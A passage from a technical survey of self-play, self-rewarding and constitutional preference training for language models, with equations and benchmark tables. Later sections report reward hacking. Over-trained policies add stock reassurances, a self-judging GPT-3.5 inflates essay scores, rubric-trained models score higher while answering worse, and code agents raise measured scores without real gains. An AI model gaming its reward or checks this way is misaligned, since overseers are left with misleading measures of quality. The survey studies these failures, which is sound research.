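$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{expert}}\left[\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_k} - R\right]^2 + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\left[\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_k} + R\right]^2$$

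A further term discourages large changes within a round. If an answer has probability $p$ under the expert and $q$ under the previous model, the reward that minimises the two squared terms is $R(p-q)/(p+q)$, which lies between $-R$ and $R$. An answer the previous model never gives would have an infinite log density ratio, but here its reward is $R$. Like SPACE, SPIF scores each answer separately.

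Li and colleagues trained three models on 50,000 demonstrations, with five random seeds. The table averages their four benchmarks after three rounds.

| Model | Start | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

SPIF came first on all three, with much smaller rewards than SPIN and a gradient that stayed mostly between 10 and 100. SPIN didn't collapse, but it did no better than supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, which needs no generated answers. SPIN's original experiments compared it with an easier baseline, further fine-tuning of a model that had already learned from this data. SPACE's lead over SPIN was also much smaller than in the SPACE paper, perhaps because these benchmarks leave out GSM8K and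 IFEval.

The theory only partly supports bounding the rewards. Li and colleagues prove a limit on how much either player could still gain by changing its strategy alone. The limit grows with the square of the maximum reward and shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. But the proof covers only the linear case, assumes that the true reward fits within the bound, and applies to the average of all the policies produced, whereas in practice people keep the last one. Bounding the reward also doesn't change the labels, so when the model's answer is better than the demonstration, SPIF still trains against it, though less forcefully.

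## Self-play when a judge ranks the model's own outputs

A judge can prevent training from penalising a model's answer that is better than the demonstration. The judge picks both the positives and the negatives from the model's own answers, so the method needs no demonstrations and the model isn't limited to matching a fixed set of answers. But the positives now change every round along with the negatives.

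### Preferences that go in a circle

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose three people rank three answers from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Scores that reproduced these majorities would have to satisfy $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% preference in every pair, when the actual majority is 67%.

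A group can produce a cycle like this even though each member is consistent. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also cites evidence of cycles in human decisions. It adds that Bradley-Terry reward models are only about 70% accurate, and that models which compare two answers directly do clearly better. That advantage may have little to do with cycles, though, since a model that reads both answers together has more information.

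Without a score, "best" needs another definition. Let $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ be the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$, and let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be its average when $y$ comes from policy $\pi$ and $y'$ from policy $\pi'$. Two policies then play a game in which each tries to win the comparison. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. This game is symmetric, so both players can use the same equilibrium policy $\pi^*$, which satisfies

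$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

In the example, $\pi^*$ outputs A, B and C a third of the time each. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) points out that training a policy to beat one fixed opponent is a weaker aim, because some other policy may still beat the trained policy.

The equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ can be much less varied than the preferences it is based on. If one answer beats each of the others just 51% of the time, $\pi^*$ gives that answer every time. A model that perfectly imitated a set of demonstrations would keep their variety.

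### SPPO

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced SPPO, which looks for the equilibrium by having the policy play against itself. Let $w_k(x,y)$ be the win rate of answer $y$ against the current policy's own answers. Each round applies what game theorists call a multiplicative-weights update:

$$w_k(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_k}\left[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\right], \qquad \pi_{k+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)\, e^{w_k(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_k(x)}$$

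This is the KL-penalised update from earlier sections, with the win rate as the reward. $Z_k$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi_{k+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)} = \frac{w_k(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z_k(x)$$

The last term is a problem because $Z_k$ is a sum over every possible answer. SPPO replaces $\log Z_k$ with $1/(2\beta)$. The policy's own answers win exactly half their comparisons with one another on average, so this would be the correct value if they all had the same win rate. Otherwise the true value is somewhat larger. Training then minimises a squared loss:

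$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(w_k(x,y) - \frac{1}{2}\right)\right]^2$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that wins 80% of its comparisons should gain 0.3 in log-probability, which makes it 1.35 times as likely, and one that wins 20% should lose 0.3. Because each answer has its own target, SPPO's loss penalises the model when a winner becomes less likely along with the loser, while the DPO loss does not. The targets are also finite, so Li and colleagues group SPPO with SPIF, their own method with bounded rewards, and group iterative DPO with SPIN.

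A round of SPPO goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes five answers to each prompt.
2. PairRM, a frozen preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares the answers with one another. Each answer's average result is the estimate of its win rate.
3. The policy trains on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked answers, moving each towards its target.
4. The trained policy replaces the current one.

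The experiments used $\beta = 0.001$, which sets the target log-probability gain for an answer with an 80% win rate at +300. An answer with a log-probability of −150 can gain at most 150, so training could never have reached such targets. As with SPIN, the length and speed of training must have limited each step more than the formula did.

In 2024, three rounds of SPPO, each on about 20,000 prompts, gave strong results for small models on AlpacaEval 2.0, the usual test. In this test, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers it wrote itself. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, rose from 17.1% to 28.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 22.9% to 38.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

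### Rock, paper, scissors

SPPO's convergence theorem covers the average of all policies produced during training, but the released model is the last one. The two can differ greatly, as in rock, paper, scissors. Suppose a policy chooses among three answers, each of which always beats one of the others and always loses to the other. It starts at 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, and applies the exact update with $\beta = 0.5$. The table gives the current policy, the average of all policies so far, and the best win rate any opponent could achieve against each.

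| Round | Current policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Best opponent's win rate | Average policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 63% | 50%, 25%, 25% | 63% |
| 10 | 14%, 10%, 76% | 83% | 25%, 39%, 36% | 57% |
| 20 | 11%, 88%, 1% | 88% | 40%, 33%, 27% | 56% |
| 30 | 3%, 1%, 96% | 98% | 27%, 37%, 37% | 55% |
| 60 | 0%, 1%, 99% | 99% | 30%, 37%, 33% | 54% |

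The policy starts with too much rock, so paper wins often and gains probability. Scissors then gains by beating paper, and rock gains by beating scissors. Each swing is wider than the last, and by round 60 the current policy is almost pure scissors, which rock beats nearly every time. The policy's average over the rounds slowly approaches one third for each move, but not smoothly.

The average policy is inconvenient to use because it requires keeping every version of the model and picking one at random for each prompt. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it.

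A language model is unlikely to cycle this cleanly, because most prompts have some answers that are simply better than others. But the published experiments couldn't have detected such a cycle, because most stop after three or four rounds, and the first full cycle in this example takes more than ten.

### Making the last policy converge

Zhang and colleagues' method, INPO, adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy. If $\tau$ is the strength of this penalty, the exact update becomes

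$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\tau/\beta}\; \pi_k(y \mid x)^{1-\tau/\beta}\; e^{w_k(x,y)/\beta}$$

The first two factors are the same kind of mixture that Alami and colleagues used to steady SPIN. In rock, paper, scissors, with the starting policy as the reference and $\tau = 0.25$, the current policy now spirals inwards and after about a dozen rounds stays close to 40% rock, 36% paper and 24% scissors. But this is the equilibrium of a game that includes the penalty, so an opponent who always plays paper still wins 58% of the time, more than against the average policy in the table.

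A weaker pull towards the reference would leave less for an opponent to exploit, but it needs smaller steps to stop the spiral. Zhang and colleagues prove that the last policy converges if $\beta$ increases steadily, which shrinks the steps. The KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium to the current policy then falls at least as fast as one over the number of rounds. The last policy also converges in Nash-MD, an older method, but Nash-MD has to sample from a mixture of the current and reference policies, which is hard to do exactly for long texts.

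INPO also avoids estimating win rates. It needs only the winner of each pair, and it pulls the log-probability gap between winner and loser, measured relative to the mixture above, towards $1/(2\beta)$. For example, suppose the policy writes two answers equally often and the judge prefers the first 80% of the time. Counting comparisons with an identical answer as ties, their win rates are 65% and 35%, so the exact update without a reference penalty widens the gap between the first and second answers by $0.3/\beta$. INPO pulls this gap towards $+1/(2\beta)$ in 80% of comparisons and towards $-1/(2\beta)$ in the other 20%, which averages to the same $0.3/\beta$.

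The proof that the two losses agree requires both answers to be random samples from the current policy. In the experiments, the policy generated eight answers to each prompt, but training used only the best and the worst, so the pairs were far from random. A knockout tournament picked these two answers with 11 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for methods that all started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The judge during training was either a Bradley-Terry reward model or a preference model that compares two answers directly.

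| Method | Reward model as judge | Preference model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 28.3% | 28.5% |
| SPPO | – | 32.8% |
| INPO without the reference penalty | 35.4% | 41.6% |
| INPO | 37.6% | 42.6% |

The reference penalty guarantees convergence in the proof, but it added only one or two points here. Three rounds are too few to test convergence, so the gain probably has another cause. For example, the penalty may keep the policy close to text that the judge ranks reliably. On this benchmark, the preference model raised INPO's score by five points but barely raised iterative DPO's.

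### Direct Nash Optimization

*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) starts from the same update as SPPO but trains on pairs. The difference between two answers' win rates determines how strongly the policy should prefer one to the other. Since win rates differ by at most 1, the target probability for the better answer never exceeds $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73, unless the win rates are rescaled. The practical version keeps only pairs with clearly different grades and treats the better answer as certain to win, which turns the loss into ordinary DPO.

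| Method | What the judge supplies | Loss | What the theory covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Estimated win rates | Squared, with a target for each answer | Average of all policies |
| Direct Nash Optimization, in practice | A grade for each answer | DPO on pairs with clearly different grades | Average of all policies, but only in the exact version |
| INPO | The winner of each pair | Squared, with a target for each pair | The last policy |

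The practical version includes an answer from a stronger model among the candidates, so it isn't pure self-play. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) implemented it independently in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. The policy wrote five answers to each prompt and GPT-4o wrote a sixth. GPT-4o then graded all six from 0 to 6. Answers that scored at least 5 became positives, and answers at least two points below them became negatives. When the policy's answer beat GPT-4o's, a one-point difference was enough, because GPT-4o tends to favour its own writing. Up to 30% of the previous round's pairs were reused in training.

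The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length in characters, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% | 2,237 and 3,786 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% | 1,375 and 7,506 |

A separate set of runs on the Llama model bears directly on false negatives. The full method reached 43.9%, compared with 35.2% for a SPIN-style rule that always labelled GPT-4o's answer as better than the policy's, and 38.0% when using only pairs that GPT-4o's answer won. Letting the policy's answers win when the judge preferred them therefore seems to have added several points, even against a much stronger model.

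These results come from single training runs, and GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and the opponent. Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that judges give higher scores to models trained on data from the judge or a related model. With Llama 3.1 70B as the grader instead of GPT-4o, the Llama model kept 62% of its gain, so not all of the gain depends on the same model grading the training data and the test. Comparisons between methods also depend on who runs them. When Tsai and colleagues ran SPPO, the trained model scored slightly below its starting model, though they tuned only the learning rate and draw no conclusion from the result.

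### A model that grades itself

All these judges are separate from the policy. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the policy itself as the judge. They argued that a frozen reward model limits the policy, and that a model that gets better at following instructions should also get better at grading answers, because grading is itself a task given by instruction.

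They began with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. For the grading examples, a model wrote the explanations and scores, and the researchers kept those that agreed with human rankings. Each round of self-rewarding then worked as follows:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model graded each answer three times. It gave one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and the grades were averaged.
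4. The highest-scoring answer became the positive and the lowest-scoring one the negative. Prompts on which these tied were dropped.
5. The model trained on the pairs with DPO.

The first of the three reported iterations is supervised fine-tuning, so the model trained on its own grades only twice. The win rates in the table are against GPT-4 Turbo and don't correct for length.

| | After fine-tuning | After one round | After two rounds |
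|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

In the second row, the model became a slightly better judge without further training on grading. Most of its skill still came from the human data, since the model fine-tuned without grading examples agreed with human rankings only 65.1% of the time. The wording of the grading instructions mattered even more, because the same model agreed only 26.6% of the time when it used a different five-point scale.

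Answers more than doubled in length, so some of the higher win rate may reflect the evaluator's bias toward long answers. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also increasingly preferred the later models to a supervised baseline, which is some evidence of real improvement. Scores on conversational tests improved least for mathematics and reasoning, and the GSM8K score fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

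### Training the judge as well

Self-rewarding trains the model to answer and improves its grading only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds pairs of judgments to the training data. The model judges each answer 11 times. For each prompt, the method picks the answer whose grades vary most, and the model compares the judgments of that answer in pairs, in both orders. The judgment that does best in these comparisons becomes the positive example, and the one that does worst becomes the negative.

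The method also limits answer length. The shortest answer with a grade close to the best becomes the positive example, and the longest answer with a grade close to the worst becomes the negative. The experiments used the same rule for ordinary self-rewarding too, and started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with some initial training on grading. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

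| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters, so length doesn't explain the improvement. The benefit of training the judge is less certain. Meta-rewarding and self-rewarding were almost level after three rounds, and most of the final gap appeared in the fourth. By then the meta-rewarding model had received no judge training for two rounds. The final meta-rewarding model agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of 170 answer pairs and the self-rewarding model on 53.0%, a difference of about eight pairs.

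Judge training stopped after two rounds because the comparisons of judgments had become badly biased. In the second round, the model preferred the judgment with the higher grade 98% of the time, up from 63% in the first. Its average grade for the same kind of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Whether or not the judge's standard changed, grades this high leave little room to tell a good answer from a better one.

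### When good and bad answers converge

The training signal can also fade when the judge's standard stays the same. The policy writes both answers in each pair, so as it improves, the rejected answers improve too. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs from four rounds of self-rewarding. The score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank by a factor of nine, and the model's internal representations of the two became more alike.

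They explain the effect through the DPO gradient, which contains the gradient of the positive answer's log-probability minus the gradient of the negative answer's. They prove that the size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the two answers' representations. If the representations converge and the constant stays bounded, the gradient vanishes. Wang and colleagues conclude that training collapses, but in their experiments self-rewarding kept improving, only more slowly.

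Errors in the labels may matter at least as much. If a judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, it picks the better of two answers 73% of the time when their scores differ by 1, but only 53% of the time when they differ by 1/9. Pairs with the smaller difference still produce a gradient, but nearly half of them train the model toward the worse answer.

Temporal Self-Rewarding keeps the two answers apart by taking them from different points in training:

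1. The current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model grades all 14.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the positive. The lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the negative, whichever model wrote it.
3. A copy of the current model trains on these pairs with DPO. This copy is the "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers, which the current model grades. If the best of them beats the existing positive, it takes its place. The negative stays the same.
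5. The current model trains on the new pairs, and the future model is discarded.

Each round trains two models, so two rounds take about as much compute as four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates for Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 6.0%, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Final, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
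| Self-rewarding | 11.0% | 15.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| With past negatives only | 11.6% | 19.7% | 27.2% | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| With past negatives and future positives | 19.1% | 29.4% | – | – | 27.9% |

Almost all of the gain came from the old negatives. The future model increased the gain from each round, but for the same amount of training it added only 0.4 points to the win rate, or 2.2 points to the length-controlled win rate.

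Using the original model's worst answers as negatives should make squeezing worse, because the current policy is unlikely to write them. They still helped here, perhaps because a clearly correct label mattered more than a negative the policy was likely to write, and because training lasted only a few rounds. T-SPIN also benefited from its initial model's answers.

The temporal method's advantage varied greatly between models. On Qwen2.5-7B, its win rate was 35.9%, compared with 18.1% for ordinary self-rewarding. On Llama 3.1 70B, the win rates were 33.7% and 32.9%. Replacing the self-judge with a separate 13B judge improved both methods on the 8B Llama, which suggests that the quality of the self-judge's grades had also limited them.

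### What the guarantees for self-rewarding cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start. Their result concerns a particular reward, the policy's own log-probability for an answer. With this reward, the exact KL-penalised update is

$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_k(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_k(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_k(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

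The update makes likely answers more likely and never changes which answer is most probable. With $\beta = 1$, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after one round, and 0.94, 0.06 and less than 0.01 after two.

The theorem bounds how often the final policy lacks confidence in its own favourite answer. Let $y_T^*(x)$ be the most probable answer after $T$ rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which its probability is $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

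$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs per round. $\kappa_0$ is the average of one divided by the probability the starting model gives its most likely answer, so it is larger when that model is less sure. $c$ is the lowest probability the model gives its most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the starting model soon stops mattering. It can still matter after a single round. Fu and colleagues prove that in the worst case, one round fails on a share of prompts of at least about $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$.

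The proof relies on several assumptions that Yuan and colleagues' method doesn't satisfy:

- The reward is a log-probability. In practice the model writes out a judgment and a grade, which can contradict its own probabilities.
- Both answers in a pair are random samples, and the loss fits the exact difference between their rewards. In practice training uses the best and worst of several answers, and DPO uses only their order.
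- The KL penalty is very weak, with $\beta$ no larger than roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$. For the 3,964 pairs in Yuan and colleagues' first round of self-rewarding, that is about 0.016, but they used 0.1.
- The model class contains the ideal policy. Nobody can check this for a large neural network.

The requirement on $c$ is the hardest to meet for long answers. If the favourite answer is as improbable as the 100-token response in the first section (about 0.00003), the first term of the bound is about $3/(\gamma\delta)$ with 3,964 pairs, however many rounds follow. That term is above 1, which makes the bound uninformative, unless the favourite answer is more than 20 times as probable as the runner-up on every prompt. The theorem fits short answers much better, such as the final result of a calculation.

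Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the model becomes more confident, not that its answers improve. If the starting model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, exact training with this reward makes the model more likely to give that answer. A judge that writes out its grades can rank a different answer higher and so correct the mistake, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

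## Constitutional self-critique and revision

If all of a model's answers to a question are harmful, a judge that only ranks them can only pick a harmful one. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by having the model rewrite its answers according to written principles. The aim was to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. The only human input on harmlessness was 16 short principles and some worked examples of how to apply them, though the training still relied on human comparisons for helpfulness.

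### Where the negatives arise

The first stage has no negatives:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that someone designed to draw out harmful content.
2. The model criticises its answer according to a randomly chosen principle.
3. It rewrites the answer in light of the criticism.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with newly drawn principles until there are four revisions.
5. A pretrained model, with no assistant training yet, learns to reproduce all four revisions.

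The last step does not use the draft. The draft's probability may fall as the revisions become more likely, but nothing lowers it directly. Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 prompts and mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

In the second stage, negatives appear, but they belong to a preference model:

1. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
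2. A separate feedback model reads the prompt, both answers and a randomly chosen principle, and gives the probability that each answer is the better one.
3. A preference model learns from these probabilities and from the human comparisons for helpfulness.
4. The policy, which starts as the model from the first stage, trains by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the preference model.

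The answer that loses a comparison is a negative example for the preference model. The policy doesn't train against that answer, although reinforcement learning makes new answers less probable when the preference model scores them poorly. All the compared answers came from the policy as it was when reinforcement learning began. Bai and colleagues expected them to resemble the policy's own answers "at least during early phases" of training, and left it to future work to update the preference model with newer answers.

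### Results and over-training

A preference model trained on human comparisons scored each revision as less harmful than the one before, but also less helpful. Bai and colleagues read samples and found that the first revision removed most of the harm and later ones changed little. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. With large models, asking for a revision without criticism worked almost as well, while small models benefited more from the criticism.

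After the second stage, crowdworkers judged the 52-billion-parameter model to be more harmless than models trained on human labels for harm, without being much less helpful. The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human labels were collected earlier, under instructions that had probably led people to reward evasion.

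Training for too long against the preference model led to reward hacking. The policy answered harmful prompts too harshly, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of these answers. When asked whether white people are superior, it correctly rejected the idea, then assured the user that they were worthy exactly as they were. The preference model had probably learned to favour kind answers, and it received no new negative examples showing when kindness becomes boilerplate.

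Bai and colleagues report that three changes helped, judging by the answers they read: rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction, using many principles instead of one, and making the labels less extreme. Less extreme labels mattered most when the feedback model reasoned before choosing, because it then committed to one answer and gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. Limiting these probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 worked better than between 0.2 and 0.8.

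The preference model's loss suggests why. If $t$ is the label and $d$ is the gap between the two answers' scores, the loss on a pair is

$$-t \log \sigma(d) - (1-t)\log \sigma(-d)$$

which is smallest at $d = \log\frac{t}{1-t}$. A label of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 4.6, and a label of 0.6 to a gap of 0.41. In the KL-penalised update with $\beta = 1$, the larger gap multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by 99, and the smaller gap multiplies them by 1.5. The preference model can still give two answers very different scores if several others lie between them, so the limit softens the reward without capping it.

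### Using the draft as the rejected answer

A later variant keeps the draft as a direct negative example, training the policy with DPO on pairs in which the revision is the chosen answer and the draft the rejected one. The labels depend only on which version came later.

Bai and colleagues give an example of what such pairs would contain. The prompt is a question about how to steal from a grocery shop without getting caught.

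| Version | Words | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 94 | Practical advice on shoplifting |
| First revision | 37 | Advises against theft and suggests assistance programmes and food banks |
| Second revision | 42 | Almost the same, slightly reworded |
| Third revision | 54 | Adds that theft harms others and oneself, and a plea not to commit a crime |
| Fourth revision | 51 | Leaves out the law and adds advice to treat others ethically and respectfully |

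If DPO uses the draft as the negative example and the first revision as the positive one, it should teach the model not to help with theft. But the revision is also much shorter than the draft, opens with a moral judgement, uses the cautious phrase "you may want to consider" and refers the reader to local services. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the two answers, so the model can lower it by learning any of these differences.

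Length alone can do this. Suppose each word is one token and training lowers the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.05. The draft loses 4.7 in total and the revision 1.85, so the gap widens by 2.85 in the revision's favour. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.56, even though the revision has become less likely and the model has learned nothing about theft. This is the likelihood displacement described earlier, made easier by the difference in length.

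Pairs made from later revisions would be worse. The second critique contains only praise for the first revision, but the procedure requires another revision. A pair made from the first and second revisions would mostly teach the model to prefer "illegal" to "against the law". The third revision mainly adds more moralising. The fourth critique includes the concern that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although nothing in the question suggests that a child asked it. A model trained on many pairs like these would probably lecture more without becoming any safer.

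Training a model to imitate the revisions, as in the original method, also passes on their tone, but it doesn't penalise the draft's direct, practical style, which would suit a question about cooking. A developer who instead trains on pairs, with the draft rejected and the revision chosen, could protect that style by including harmless requests for which the direct answer is chosen.

### Training the model to revise

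Lee, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *SGPO*, used draft-and-revision pairs for general helpfulness, with a model that had first learned to make revisions. They didn't use a constitution. Their method has two parts:

1. The policy answers a small set of prompts. GPT-4 Turbo improves each answer, with a good reference answer as a guide. Its instructions are to stay close to the original wording and not to exceed the quality of the reference. The policy then learns to produce these improved answers from its own drafts.
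2. On a much larger set of prompts, the policy writes a draft and improves it, this time with the reference answer in view. DPO trains the policy with the improved version as the positive and the draft as the negative.

A revision that stays close to the draft has fewer incidental differences from it. But if the model represents the two similarly, the risk of likelihood displacement rises.

GPT-4 Turbo judged its own improved answers better than the drafts in about 87% of comparisons. If that figure is right, roughly one pair in eight had the wrong label or no clear winner, even with a strong model doing the editing. The figure doesn't measure how often the trained policy's own revisions were better. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Lee and colleagues report improvements over ordinary DPO of up to 16% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 17% on Arena-Hard, another test of chat models. They say the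 method needs no external preference data. That is true of the second part, but the model learned what counts as an improvement from GPT-4 Turbo and the reference answers.

### A small model that repeated itself

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse*, tried Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B, which has less than a sixth as many parameters as the model in the original work. After instruction tuning, the model criticised and revised its answers to prompts from Anthropic's collection. Zhang then trained it on the final revisions from 10,000 conversations. For the second stage, the model wrote two answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o chose the less harmful one. Zhang trained the policy on 5,000 of these pairs with DPO instead of using a separate preference model, so the rejected answers served directly as negative examples.

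| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench score, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench score, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench score, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The model became considerably harder to misuse, but its answers in MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, got worse, mostly in the second turn. Zhang also found that some answers ended with the same polite closing lines again and again, offering further help and wishing the user a great day.

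Zhang calls this model collapse and traces it to the first stage, where many of the revisions contained repeated emojis. In this explanation, the model learned to repeat emojis and then began repeating whole sentences. The problem would then come from the positive examples. It would also have little to do with feedback over many rounds, because each stage ran only once.

The explanation is plausible, but Zhang didn't retrain the model on cleaned revisions to test it. DPO may also have contributed, since Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing can make models repeat phrases. Zhang concludes that the ability to self-improve emerges in larger models, but testing one small model isn't enough to establish this. The 52-billion-parameter model differed in its starting point and training as well as its size.

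In one of Zhang's examples, a comparison favored the worse answer. The prompt is a question about the most effective bank robbers. One answer explains that robbery is a serious crime and that a robber's success is no reason for celebration. The other declines because the question would require "an immense amount of research". GPT-4o, applying the principle of choosing the answer with less toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, picked the second answer. Neither answer is toxic, so the principle gave little reason to prefer either, but the pair still trained the model to give a dubious excuse instead of an honest explanation.

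### Higher marks for worse essays

Repeated self-criticism can go wrong even without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used the same language model as both author and judge to edit 23 personal essays from college applications. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay out of 10 and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. People with a background in the humanities scored every version using the same written criteria, without seeing the earlier versions or the feedback.

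When GPT-3.5 both revised the text and judged it, its scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores rose steadily only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or later declined.

A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay on its own, gave marks close to the human ones. GPT-3.5 could therefore grade the essays reasonably well, but it gave inflated marks during the shared conversation. The gap between the judge's marks and the human marks was large when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and statistically insignificant when one saw more rounds than the other. Pan and colleagues suspect that a model makes the same mistakes as author and judge, so its edits move towards text that it wrongly rates highly. GPT-4 also gave inflated marks, but the human marks for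 its later essays rose too.

If someone had used GPT-3.5's essays for draft-and-revision training, some pairs from the later rounds would have had the worse version as the positive example. The experiment suggests stopping after one or two revisions and having a judge compare the result with the draft in a fresh conversation. The sample was small, the models are now old, and essay quality is subjective, so the results are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

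Newer tests find similar gaps when a model trains on written criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is a 2026 study of rubrics that includes medical questions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared a rubric-trained model with the untrained one, using two judges:

| Judge | Change in rubric coverage | Change on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +5.5 points | −28.1 points |
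| Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training scorer | +17.7 points | −8.2 points |

Both judges scored the model higher on rubric coverage but lower on the physicians' criteria. The judge related to the training scorer showed a larger gain and a smaller loss than the other judge. A developer who tests a model with a judge closely related to the one used in training could therefore miss much of the damage.

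The pattern also appears in code, where the score comes from running a program. An earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, included in *SpecBench* (2026), examined agents that repeatedly revised code to raise its score. In 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics processors, the agent improved the measured score without improving performance on the real task. The same happened in 46.8% of attempts on a set of algorithm problems. Execution feedback is therefore reliable only to the extent that the test measures the real goal.

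### A critic that learns from checkable tasks

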